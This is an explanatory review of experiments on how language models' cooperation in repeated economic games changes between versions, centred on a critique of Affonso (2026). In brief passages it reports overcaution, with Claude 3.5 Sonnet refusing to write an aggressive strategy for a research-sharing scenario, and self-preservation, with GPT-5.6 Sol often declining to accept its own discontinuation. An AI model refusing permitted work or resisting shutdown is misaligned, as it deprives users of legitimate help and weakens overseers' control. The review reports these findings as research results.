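# How the strategic behavior of language models changes from version to version

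## What is measured, and what counts as a new version

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The text they produce can be a move in a game, so researchers test them with the small formal games that economists use to study cooperation and fairness in people. These tests have practical relevance because companies now let models shop and bargain for customers, which involves dealing with other parties who have their own interests. A model's strategic disposition is how it tends to choose in such situations when nobody has told it how to play.

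In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, with large shifts between successive versions in the same product line. Each release may have its own disposition, or the disposition may come from the developer (the company that trains the model) and carry over from one release to the next. It may also depend on the model's size and on whether it is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Choosing between these explanations requires care about what the games measure and what counts as a new version.

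### The games

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version the points are as follows, with your own points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both reason this way end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

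Researchers usually have the same two players meet for ten rounds, so that each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. If both know that the game ends after round 10, however, an argument called backward induction predicts that they will defect throughout. A player who cares only about points defects in round 10, as in a single game, because no round follows it. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round 9 can't secure cooperation in round 10, and they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) note in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that the argument applies only when there is a known last round; in a game without one, strategies that cooperate conditionally can be worthwhile.

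People do not play as the argument predicts. Affonso collects figures from earlier experiments in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in single games and 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of games of known length. So a model that cooperates in round 10 is not necessarily malfunctioning. It may give weight to something besides its own points, or it may not carry the induction through, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

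Four other games come up repeatedly.

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how many tokens to put into a common pot, and everyone benefits from the pot whether or not they contributed. Affonso used groups of four in which each contributed token returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 tokens to every player, so contributors lose tokens by giving but the group as a whole gains them.

In the dictator game, one player divides 100 tokens and the other must accept the split. A purely self-interested player would keep everything, but people typically give away 20 to 30.

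The ultimatum game adds a veto, so the second player can refuse the proposed split and leave both players with nothing. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept an offer of 1 out of 100, but people turn down offers they find unfair, and proposers usually offer 40 to 50.

In the trust game, an investor chooses how many of ten tokens to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so a selfish investor would send nothing. But people send about half of their tokens and return about 37% of the tripled amount.

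The dictator and ultimatum games are most useful as a pair. A model that offers 45 tokens in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, and 5 in the dictator game, where the other player cannot, is guarding against refusal. A model that offers 45 in both games looks more like a fair player.

### How a model plays

The language model plays the whole game through a text prompt. Affonso used Akata and colleagues' format, which has three parts. The rules set out the choices, the points and the number of rounds. The history lists both players' choices and earnings in each round so far. The query asks for the next choice. A program reads the model's answer, works out the points, adds a line to the history and sends the longer prompt back for the next round. The history is the model's only information about its opponent.

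The prompt does not use the words "cooperate" and "defect", whose ordinary meanings could sway a model. Akata and colleagues labeled the options F and J. Affonso drew one of six letter pairs at random for each game and shuffled the order of the options, in case a model favors a certain letter or the first option. Models evidently still recognize the game from its payoffs, since they write about cooperating and the "dominant strategy" in the sample answers that Affonso prints.

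Studies also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, so a repeated game should go nearly the same way. At 1.0 the software draws from the probabilities the model assigns, so an experimenter needs repeated trials to estimate a tendency. Akata and colleagues used 0 and allowed an answer of a single token (roughly, one short word), which left no room for written reasoning. Affonso used 1.0 and allowed thousands of tokens. The two studies' cooperation figures are therefore not comparable, even if the table of points is the same.

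The number of trials affects how reliable the results are. Affonso ran five trials for each combination of game and opponent with 16 mostly cheaper models, but only one with the nine frontier models. Ten rounds of one game also can't be counted as ten independent observations, because a single early defection can affect every later round.

Some small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's behavior. When Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it never again cooperated with an opponent that had defected once, even when they relabeled the options, reordered them, or turned points into dollars or coins. But when they added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. Comparing two versions therefore requires using exactly the same prompt.

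### Three measures of cooperation

The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which the model picks the cooperative option. Conditional cooperation splits this rate in two, according to whether the opponent cooperated or defected in the previous round. Final-round cooperation is the cooperation rate in the last round of a game of known length, when the opponent can no longer punish a defection.

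The cooperation rate is the number most readers will see quoted, and it is easy to misread because it depends on the opponents as well as the player. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a simple program that cooperates in round 1 and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates 10 times against an opponent that always cooperates, but only once against one that always defects. In a tournament with one opponent of each kind, it cooperates in 11 of 20 rounds, or 55%. With one cooperator and three defectors, the same program cooperates in 13 of 40 rounds, or 32.5%. A player that flips a coin every round stays near 50% in both tournaments, so tit-for-tat appears more cooperative than the coin-flipper in the first and less cooperative in the second.

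An average therefore depends on the opponents, and so does the final-round cooperation rate. In round 10, tit-for-tat cooperates with the cooperator and defects against the defectors, which gives 50% in the first tournament and 25% in the second. A final-round rate near 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a player is especially inclined to cooperate at the end. Conditional cooperation depends less on the opponents. In both tournaments, tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time after the opponent cooperates and 0% after the opponent defects, while the coin-flipper cooperates about 50% of the time after either move. This measure can still mislead if a model also reacts to moves before the previous round or to the round number.

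The usual remedy is a fixed-strategy opponent, a simple program such as tit-for-tat that plays by the same rule against every model. Affonso used 13 of them for the prisoner's dilemma. But the 16 cheaper models in that study also played one another, while the nine frontier models played only the programs, so the two groups' averages come from different sets of opponents. The study's overall cooperation rate also pools ten games. Seven are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The other three include the El Farol bar problem, in which each player decides whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not too full. Which choice counts as cooperative in that game is unclear.

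### Release, snapshot, alias

A release is a model that a developer publishes under a new version name or number, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Successive releases that share a name form a model family, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A snapshot is a narrower unit: one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces) that a user can request by an exact identifier. An alias is a general name that the developer can later point to a different snapshot, so a researcher who runs the same code against an alias in March and again in September may test two different models.

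The identifiers do not make clear which are aliases and which are snapshots. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. But `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with that generation. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `gpt-6-astra` as that model's only snapshot, while OpenAI's *Changelog* says that `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`.

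Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. A "latest" name is an alias that Google moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. For example, `gemini-flash-latest` moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, according to the copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). OpenAI's `chat-latest` moves more often. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026 and had updated it five times by November 24.

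The company announced each of those changes. A silent update changes the system behind a name without telling users, and outsiders can detect it only by running the same test again. An announced change can be nearly as hard to trace afterwards. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a researcher or developer knew that `gpt-4o` pointed to the snapshot of August 6, 2024, but had to ask other users when that had started.

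Pinning a snapshot solves most of this. Anthropic keeps the weights behind an identifier fixed but warns that it may change the software around them, which can shift behavior slightly. Providers also retire snapshots. Google's *model versions* describes retired models as permanently deactivated. Google has already shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models in Affonso's study, so nobody can rerun that part of the experiment through Google.

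### What can change between versions

A new version number can cover changes of at least six kinds, and a developer may well make several at once.

The pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, usually grows and gets more recent. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the stated knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra is April 30, 2026. Newer data may well include papers about language models playing these games.

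Model size also changes between versions, and the newer model is sometimes smaller. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-5 alongside a smaller "mini" and a still smaller "nano". GPT-5 nano is a generation newer than GPT-4o mini but a size smaller, so if it cooperates less, either difference could be the cause. OpenAI switched to the names Sol, Terra and Luna with GPT-5.6, so we can now only guess from the names which sizes correspond.

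Post-training is the stage after pretraining that shapes how a model answers, partly by rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. It is the obvious place to look for a company's own habits, but it is hard to examine from outside because companies seldom fully describe what changed in a new release.

The default reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons when the request does not specify an amount, is easier to overlook. OpenAI set it to medium for GPT-5, to none for GPT-5.1 and back to medium for GPT-5.5. A script that left the setting blank would therefore have tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning but GPT-5.1 without it. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* warns programmers about this problem. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting and does not accept a custom temperature, so part of the older protocol cannot be used with it.

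Hidden instructions are text that a company places before the user's text, especially in its chat apps. Affonso connected to the models directly and added none. When a researcher types the same game into a chat app, the model also receives whatever hidden instructions the company is using at the time.

The last item is the serving software, which passes requests to the model and turns its probabilities into words. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said that the weights had not changed. A change like this probably has little effect on how the model plays a ten-round game, but only a repeated test would confirm that.

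### What each explanation predicts

Suppose two companies each publish three models, and all six play the same games against the same fixed programs. If one company's models cooperate 60, 62 and 58% of the time and the other's 20, 23 and 18%, the difference probably comes from the company. If the rates are instead 60, 15 and 45% for one company and 20, 55 and 30% for the other, knowing the company does little to predict how often a model cooperates, and the disposition seems to belong to each snapshot. That second conclusion requires gaps between snapshots that are clearly larger than the gaps between two runs of the same snapshot.

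A company's models may also resemble each other because they are all large, or because they all reason before they answer. If size explains the resemblance, small models from different companies should behave alike. If reasoning explains it, changing the reasoning effort of a single snapshot should change its cooperation rate. A disposition that comes from the developer should still distinguish small models from different companies, and it should persist when reasoning effort changes. It should also appear in more than one game. If a company's models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but show no common pattern in how they divide tokens, they share at most a very narrow trait.

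A company's training can cause a disposition in one model without that disposition lasting into later ones. If the rate of a behavior in a company's models falls from 60% to 15% in a year, its training may well be responsible for both rates. But a buyer who knew only the company's name and the first rate could not have predicted the second, so for prediction the disposition belonged to the snapshot rather than the company.

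## The view that each release has its own disposition

The best evidence for this view comes from Affonso's study, in which successive models from the same company played the same games. The study covered 25 models and 38 games, with 51,906 trials, each a complete game against one opponent. In OpenAI's and Google's product lines, the cooperation rate changed by as much as 32 percentage points from one model to the next. It should have stayed roughly the same if each company gave all its models the same disposition.

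### Two groups of models

The first group consisted of 16 mostly small, cheap models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They played each other, copies of themselves and the fixed programs, five times per combination. The second group consisted of nine frontier models that cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, so Affonso had them play only the fixed programs, and only once.

The paper gives 54,560 trials for the first group alone, which is more than its total of 51,906 for both groups. Its list of trials per model matches the total, with 47,969 for the first group and 3,937 for the second. The 54,560 figure may be the number of trials that Affonso planned.

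The cooperation rates come from ten of the 38 games. In the other games, the models play with similar competence, which helps rule out the explanation that models with low cooperation rates are simply bad at games. In coordination games, where both players gain by matching each other, all 25 models score between 0.62 and 0.85. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for those scores and 0.11 for games that reward thinking several steps ahead. The cooperation rates vary much more widely, with a coefficient of about 0.5.

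OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have at least six entries in the study, enough to compare one version with the next:

| Product line | Model | Cooperation rate, % (95% interval) | Cooperation trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 (47.1–53.4) | 439 |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 (34.9–42.0) | 432 |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 (5.3–7.4) | 414 |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 (13.0–17.1) | 466 |
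| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 (1.0–1.9) | 378 |
| OpenAI frontier | GPT-4.1 | 53.7 (45.2–62.2) | 68 |
| | GPT-5.3 | 23.0 (17.0–29.0) | 90 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4 (39.8–57.0) | 80 |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 (7.6–9.1) | 616 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 (26.0–31.0) | 587 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 26.5 (24.1–28.9) | 564 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 (53.8–59.7) | 549 |
| Gemini Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 (47.3–65.1) | 61 |
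| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 (25.6–45.9) | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 (36.5–43.1) | 528 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning on | 39.3 (36.0–42.6) | 508 |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 (62.4–75.5) | 87 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 (63.7–78.0) | 90 |
| Claude Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 (62.3–78.6) | 71 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 (63.8–79.3) | 72 |

The remaining five models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, range from 19.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 49.4% (Qwen 3.5 Flash).

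The intervals treat each trial, not each round, as one observation, and they cover only chance variation between trials.

### Three product lines

The cleanest comparisons are between small models of the same type. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%, and its Nano models fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%. In each line, the intervals of successive releases do not overlap. All eight models belong to the first group, so they faced the same field of opponents.

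The two companies' cooperation rates moved in opposite directions, which makes an industry-wide cause unlikely. For example, if every newer model had been trained on more papers about the prisoner's dilemma and this made models defect, Google's rates should have fallen along with OpenAI's.

Affonso did not repeat the whole test on one snapshot to measure how much its rate varies, but the study tested two models twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.8% and 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.5% and 26.5%. Each model's two scores differed by at most two points even though a setting had changed, while successive releases in the three lines differed by 12 to 32 points.

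Conditional cooperation rates show more clearly what changed. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 62.9% and GPT-5 Mini 10.5%. After an opponent defected, the figures were 18.3%, 5.6% and 2.8%. GPT-4.1 Mini therefore treated cooperative opponents almost as GPT-4o Mini had but was much less forgiving of defection, while GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated in either case.

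In the Flash line, the rate after cooperation rose from 12.5% to 54.0% to 83.6%, while the rate after defection rose from 6.1% to 11.1% and then fell to 0.3%. Gemini 3 Flash cooperates much more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash after an opponent cooperates, and much less often after an opponent defects. A company that had tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash would have mispredicted both rates for Gemini 3 Flash.

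We can't tell from this what caused the changes. For example, the GPT-5 models reason before answering by default, which may partly explain the fall for OpenAI's models.

### Reversals between point releases

If Google's models became more cooperative with every release, a buyer could expect the next one to be more cooperative too. The case for the release view is therefore strongest where a trend breaks. Affonso's supplementary table contains two such breaks that are not in the paper's abstract.

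Cooperation changed by more than 20 points between some releases only 0.1 apart in version number. OpenAI's frontier models fell by 31 points after GPT-4.1, then regained 25 between GPT-5.3, which cooperated in 23.0% of decisions, and GPT-5.4, which cooperated in 48.4%. Google's rate fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both changes run opposite to the trends in the abstract, which describes OpenAI's cooperation as falling and Google's as rising.

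Affonso suggests that GPT-5.4 cooperates more than GPT-5 Mini and Nano because it is larger. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.3, which the study also classes as a frontier model, cooperated less than half as often as GPT-5.4.

Although there was only one trial per combination, chance alone is unlikely to explain either of these gaps. The standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 36 points for the GPT gap and 7 to 34 points for the Gemini gap.

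Missing trials are a more serious problem. Every frontier model was supposed to play the same programs in the same games, yet GPT-5.3 has 90 cooperation trials, GPT-5.4 has 80, Gemini 3 Pro has 61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 56. Unreadable answers can't explain the differences, because the paper reports a rate below 1% for every model. If many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's missing trials were against friendly programs, its average is too low.

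The GPT reversal holds despite this problem. Even if GPT-5.4 had defected in every round of ten additional trials, its cooperation rate would be 43%, still far above 23%. The Gemini reversal would not hold under an equally harsh assumption, but it can be checked using round 1, when no opponent has moved yet and the mix of opponents cannot affect the choice. In that round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 53 of 61 trials (87%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35 of 56 (63%). A different mix of games could still contribute to that gap.

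Conditional cooperation also supports this view. After an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5.3 cooperated 34.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 64.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.8%. The 15-point gap between the Gemini models is smaller than the 20-point gap in their averages, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro's opponents cooperated less, in 52% of the preceding rounds compared with 67% for Gemini 3 Pro's opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have caused some of this difference, since a program such as tit-for-tat responds to an early defection by defecting too.

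### How the models play the last round

Affonso also sorts models by what they do when the end of the game is near. A "terminal cooperator" still cooperates more than half the time in round 10. A "strategic exploiter" cooperates more than half the time in round 9 and less than 10% of the time in round 10. An "unconditional defector" stays below 20% throughout. The paper prints round-by-round figures for nine models, which look like this next to their conditional cooperation (all in percent):

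| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
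| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 trials in round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Affonso compares this to a theory that the economist David Kreps and colleagues published in 1982. In that theory, a selfish player cooperates early on because the opponent may mistake it for a genuine cooperator and cooperate in return. In the last round, a reputation for cooperating is no longer useful, so the player defects.

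The final-round rate in the Claude result depends on the opponents. Opus 4.6 plays close to tit-for-tat, nearly always cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, and its rate barely changes between rounds 9 and 10. Its final-round rate of 57% therefore probably reflects how many of the programs were still cooperating.

Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, because the Claude models write about fairness even in the last round. He concedes that they may not apply backward induction to these games, and what a model writes about fairness is weak evidence of why it made its choice.

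The two Sonnet models are the clearest example of a change that an average can hide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have similar overall cooperation rates, 69.0% and 70.9%. Each cooperated in 53 trials in round 9, but in round 10 Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in only 28, while Sonnet 4.6 again cooperated in 53. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and missing trials have little effect on it because the two models have almost the same number of trials (87 and 90).

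This barely shows in the average because the last round is only a tenth of the game, so Sonnet 4.5's 25 extra defections lower its overall rate by about three points. But the last round may matter most to a customer whose agent is about to close a one-off deal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that in a single game, a stable average across many agents can conceal that individual agents keep changing their policy.

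Sonnet 4.5 also differs from Opus 4.5, a model of the same generation. Opus 4.5 cooperated in 56.3% of final rounds, close to both 4.6 models, so Sonnet 4.5 is the only exception among the four. We would expect this if last-round play depended on the individual release.

Affonso's labels for conditional cooperation are less useful than the figures behind them. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates and less than 10% after its opponent defects. A "grudge-holder" also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. Affonso labels Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder, although after defection Opus cooperated in 8 of 179 rounds and Gemini in 5 of 181. Affonso likens grudge-holders to grim trigger, a program that never cooperates again once its opponent has defected. But tit-for-tat,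 which returns to cooperation the round after its opponent does, would also count as a grudge-holder, because it never cooperates immediately after a defection.

The paper's labels can mislead. It classifies GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, like the Claude models, but GPT-4.1 cooperates only 1.5% of the time after defection, which makes it a grudge-holder by the paper's definition. Its cooperation rate also drops from 47.1% in round 9 to 1.5% in round 10. In both respects it looks more like Gemini 3 Pro than like Claude, even though it is a generation older than Gemini 3 Pro and was trained by a different company.

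Other experiments suggest that these differences depend on the game being repeated and having a known end. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, in which the prompts gave no hint that the game would end after round 15. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the last round, though the players could also send each other messages, which may have raised cooperation. Still, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 might have differed little in either kind of game.

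### Claims that go beyond the figures

Some of Affonso's most quotable numbers exaggerate the change between versions. The paper reports a "33-fold" fall at OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso compared the smallest model he had from each generation, but one is a Mini and the other a Nano, so size changes along with version. The fall is eightfold from Mini to Mini and tenfold from Nano to Nano. Ratios are also a poor guide when one rate is close to zero. The tenfold fall in the Nano line is 14 percentage points, hardly more than the 12 points between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini.

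The paper then wrongly applies this ratio to defection, warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects "33 times more frequently". GPT-4o Mini already defects in 49.7% of its decisions, so even a model that always defected would do so only about twice as often. GPT-5 Mini defects in 93.7%, about 1.9 times as often. That is still a large change for a company that relies on the model to cooperate.

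The claim of a steady decline at OpenAI has a similar weakness. Affonso orders five small models as GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and the rates fall at every step. Two of the four steps go from a Mini to a Nano of the same generation, and the series omits the three frontier models, whose rates fall and then rise.

An illustration near the start of the paper could also mislead readers about Claude. It shows Opus 4.6 cooperating after its opponent has defected, with the explanation that cooperation benefits both players in the long run. Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 4.5% of the rounds that followed a defection.

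Affonso calls the developer the "dominant predictor" of cooperation and says that it explains more of the variation than size, reasoning or generation. He does not himself conclude that each release has its own disposition. The table he cites lists each company's mean and range, but not how much variation each factor explains. Some of the means also don't match the paper's other figures. The six Claude entries average 60.2%, but the table gives Anthropic 55.2%. The claim may still be correct, but supporting it requires a calculation that the paper does not include and that accounts for the two groups' different opponents.

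Anthropic's models are the main reason to take the claim seriously. The four Sonnet and Opus models score within 2.5 points of one another, and both lines barely changed between 4.5 and 4.6. That is only one step between versions, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports stability over a longer span, with strategies written by Claude 4.6 closely matching those of the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same study, aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated with each other 8% of the time, and those from Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. But the researchers had told the models which attitude to adopt, so the comparison partly measures how each model interprets the word "aggressive".

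The companies differ in a similar way in their models' written explanations. Affonso compared the wording and found that the Claude models resembled one another, while OpenAI's models were on average closer to other companies' models than to each other. When he removed Anthropic from the analysis, two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. The view that each release has its own disposition therefore fits OpenAI and Google better than it fits Anthropic.

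### Models released since spring 2026

The newest models in Affonso's paper are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. He offers a public dashboard and open-source software that others can extend to new models. The more recent experiments mostly use other games, so their results can't extend his series, but some provide evidence about whether the patterns he found hold.

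*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. All three responded strongly to how their partner played, cooperating 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. In the last round, however, their behavior varied from model to model, as it did in Affonso's games.

Models can also stop paying in the last round for harmless reasons, which a final-round rate alone would not distinguish from exploitation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds and risk a loss if the pool misses a target. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped paying in the last round mostly when the pool had already reached the target and another payment would have achieved nothing. When GPT-5.6 Luna played against copies of itself, groups that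 were exactly on pace before the last round reached the target in 92% of 99 games, but groups that were ahead of pace did so in only 27% of 26 games, apparently because too many players left the final payment to someone else.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models in simulated environments instead of games with a table of points. In one environment, players must spend time cleaning so that apples will grow for everyone. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials, while Opus 5.5's cleaning declined somewhat but stayed high. In the other, apples don't grow back if players pick them too quickly. Opus 5.5 waited, but all the other models picked almost as greedily as a program designed to be greedy. This fits the earlier Claude results, but Opus 5.5 also had to work out how the apples grow back, so the result may reflect ability as much as disposition.

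The tasks in some other recent studies are too different to compare even loosely. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6 Sol could accept its own discontinuation in return for 10,000 credits for another model, and it did so less than half the time in most conditions. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured consideration for other models' welfare. It tested one model from each of five companies, so its results can't separate a company's general tendencies from those of one release.

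The same limitation applies to *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the recent study whose design is closest to Affonso's. It uses ten rounds, the same payoffs and four fixed programs, with 30 runs per condition where Affonso had one for his frontier models. It tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, one model from each developer. Running the same test on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 would show whether the 25-point gap between them persists across repeated runs.

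## The view that the developer's training sets the disposition

If a company's training gives its models a lasting disposition, a model and its successor should play alike even if they are a year or more apart. Two generations of Claude appear to do so. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost identical to that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that OpenAI's and Google's models have distinctive and persistent "strategic fingerprints".

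### Writing the strategy before the game

Affonso's models chose one move at a time. Willis and colleagues asked each model to write a complete strategy before play began, because earlier research had found that models choosing move by move often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, following three instructions that the researchers call "attitudes". GPT-4o then turned every strategy, including those Claude wrote, into a short Python program.

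The 75 programs played one another in a tournament, with the usual payoffs and 1,000 rounds per match. The researchers also ran a noisy version, in which each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

The experiments used three prompts. With the Default prompt, the model gets a description of the game and writes a strategy with a given attitude. With the Refine prompt, it criticizes and rewrites its Default strategy. With the Prose prompt, it first writes a strategy for a real-world situation that has the same structure as the game, such as a trade negotiation, and is described without the vocabulary of game theory. It then gets a description of the game and adapts the strategy to it.

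An early Prose scenario involved academic researchers who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the experimenters moved the story to commercial engineering, and Claude complied. The refusals probably came from post-training, when companies usually teach models what to refuse. Such an effect can be narrow, since changing the story's setting removed it.

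The researchers told the models how to play, so these experiments don't strictly measure a strategic disposition. The neutral strategies come closest to showing one, and they are similar across companies. With the Default prompt, GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds. The figure was at least 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models, and 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Models from all three companies therefore tend to write cooperative strategies when the prompt doesn't ask for aggression or cooperation. The models differ mostly in their aggressive strategies.

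### One birth and one death

To find out which attitude would spread if people copied whatever worked, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Theirs had 12 players, each with a fixed attitude. For every match, a player draws one of the 25 strategies written for its attitude. Each step of the process has three parts:

1. Every player plays a match against each of the other 11 and adds up its points.
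2. The software picks one player to copy. A player with twice as many points is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, regardless of points.

The steps repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude. An attitude that has died out cannot come back.

In a population with four players of each attitude, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results with the Default prompt give the following probabilities for one step. Per round, an aggressive player earns on average 1.56 points from each of the three other aggressive players, 1.42 from each cooperative player and 1.44 from each neutral player, for a total of 16.1. A cooperative player's total is 26.5 and a neutral player's is 26.7. The four aggressive players therefore earn 23% of all the points, so the new copy is aggressive 23% of the time, while the player it replaces is aggressive a third of the time. As a result,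 the number of aggressive players rises by one with a probability of about 15%, falls by one with a probability of about 26%, and otherwise stays the same. Over many steps, this difference usually eliminates the aggressive players.

If all three attitudes earned the same, each would take over in proportion to its share of the starting population. The benchmark is therefore 33% when the population starts with four players of each kind. The researchers also started some runs with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, which raises the benchmark for aggression to 67%. They ran the process 100 times for each condition, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran it 500 times.

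### The match between two Claudes

With the Default prompt, no noise and a balanced start, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations ended up all aggressive in 4% of runs, all cooperative in 49% and all neutral in 47%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 2%, 49% and 49%. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the two models indistinguishable in this respect and concludes that the basic disposition of Anthropic's models may be stable across generations. Affonso's finding that four Claude frontier models cooperated at nearly the same rate also suggests a stable disposition.

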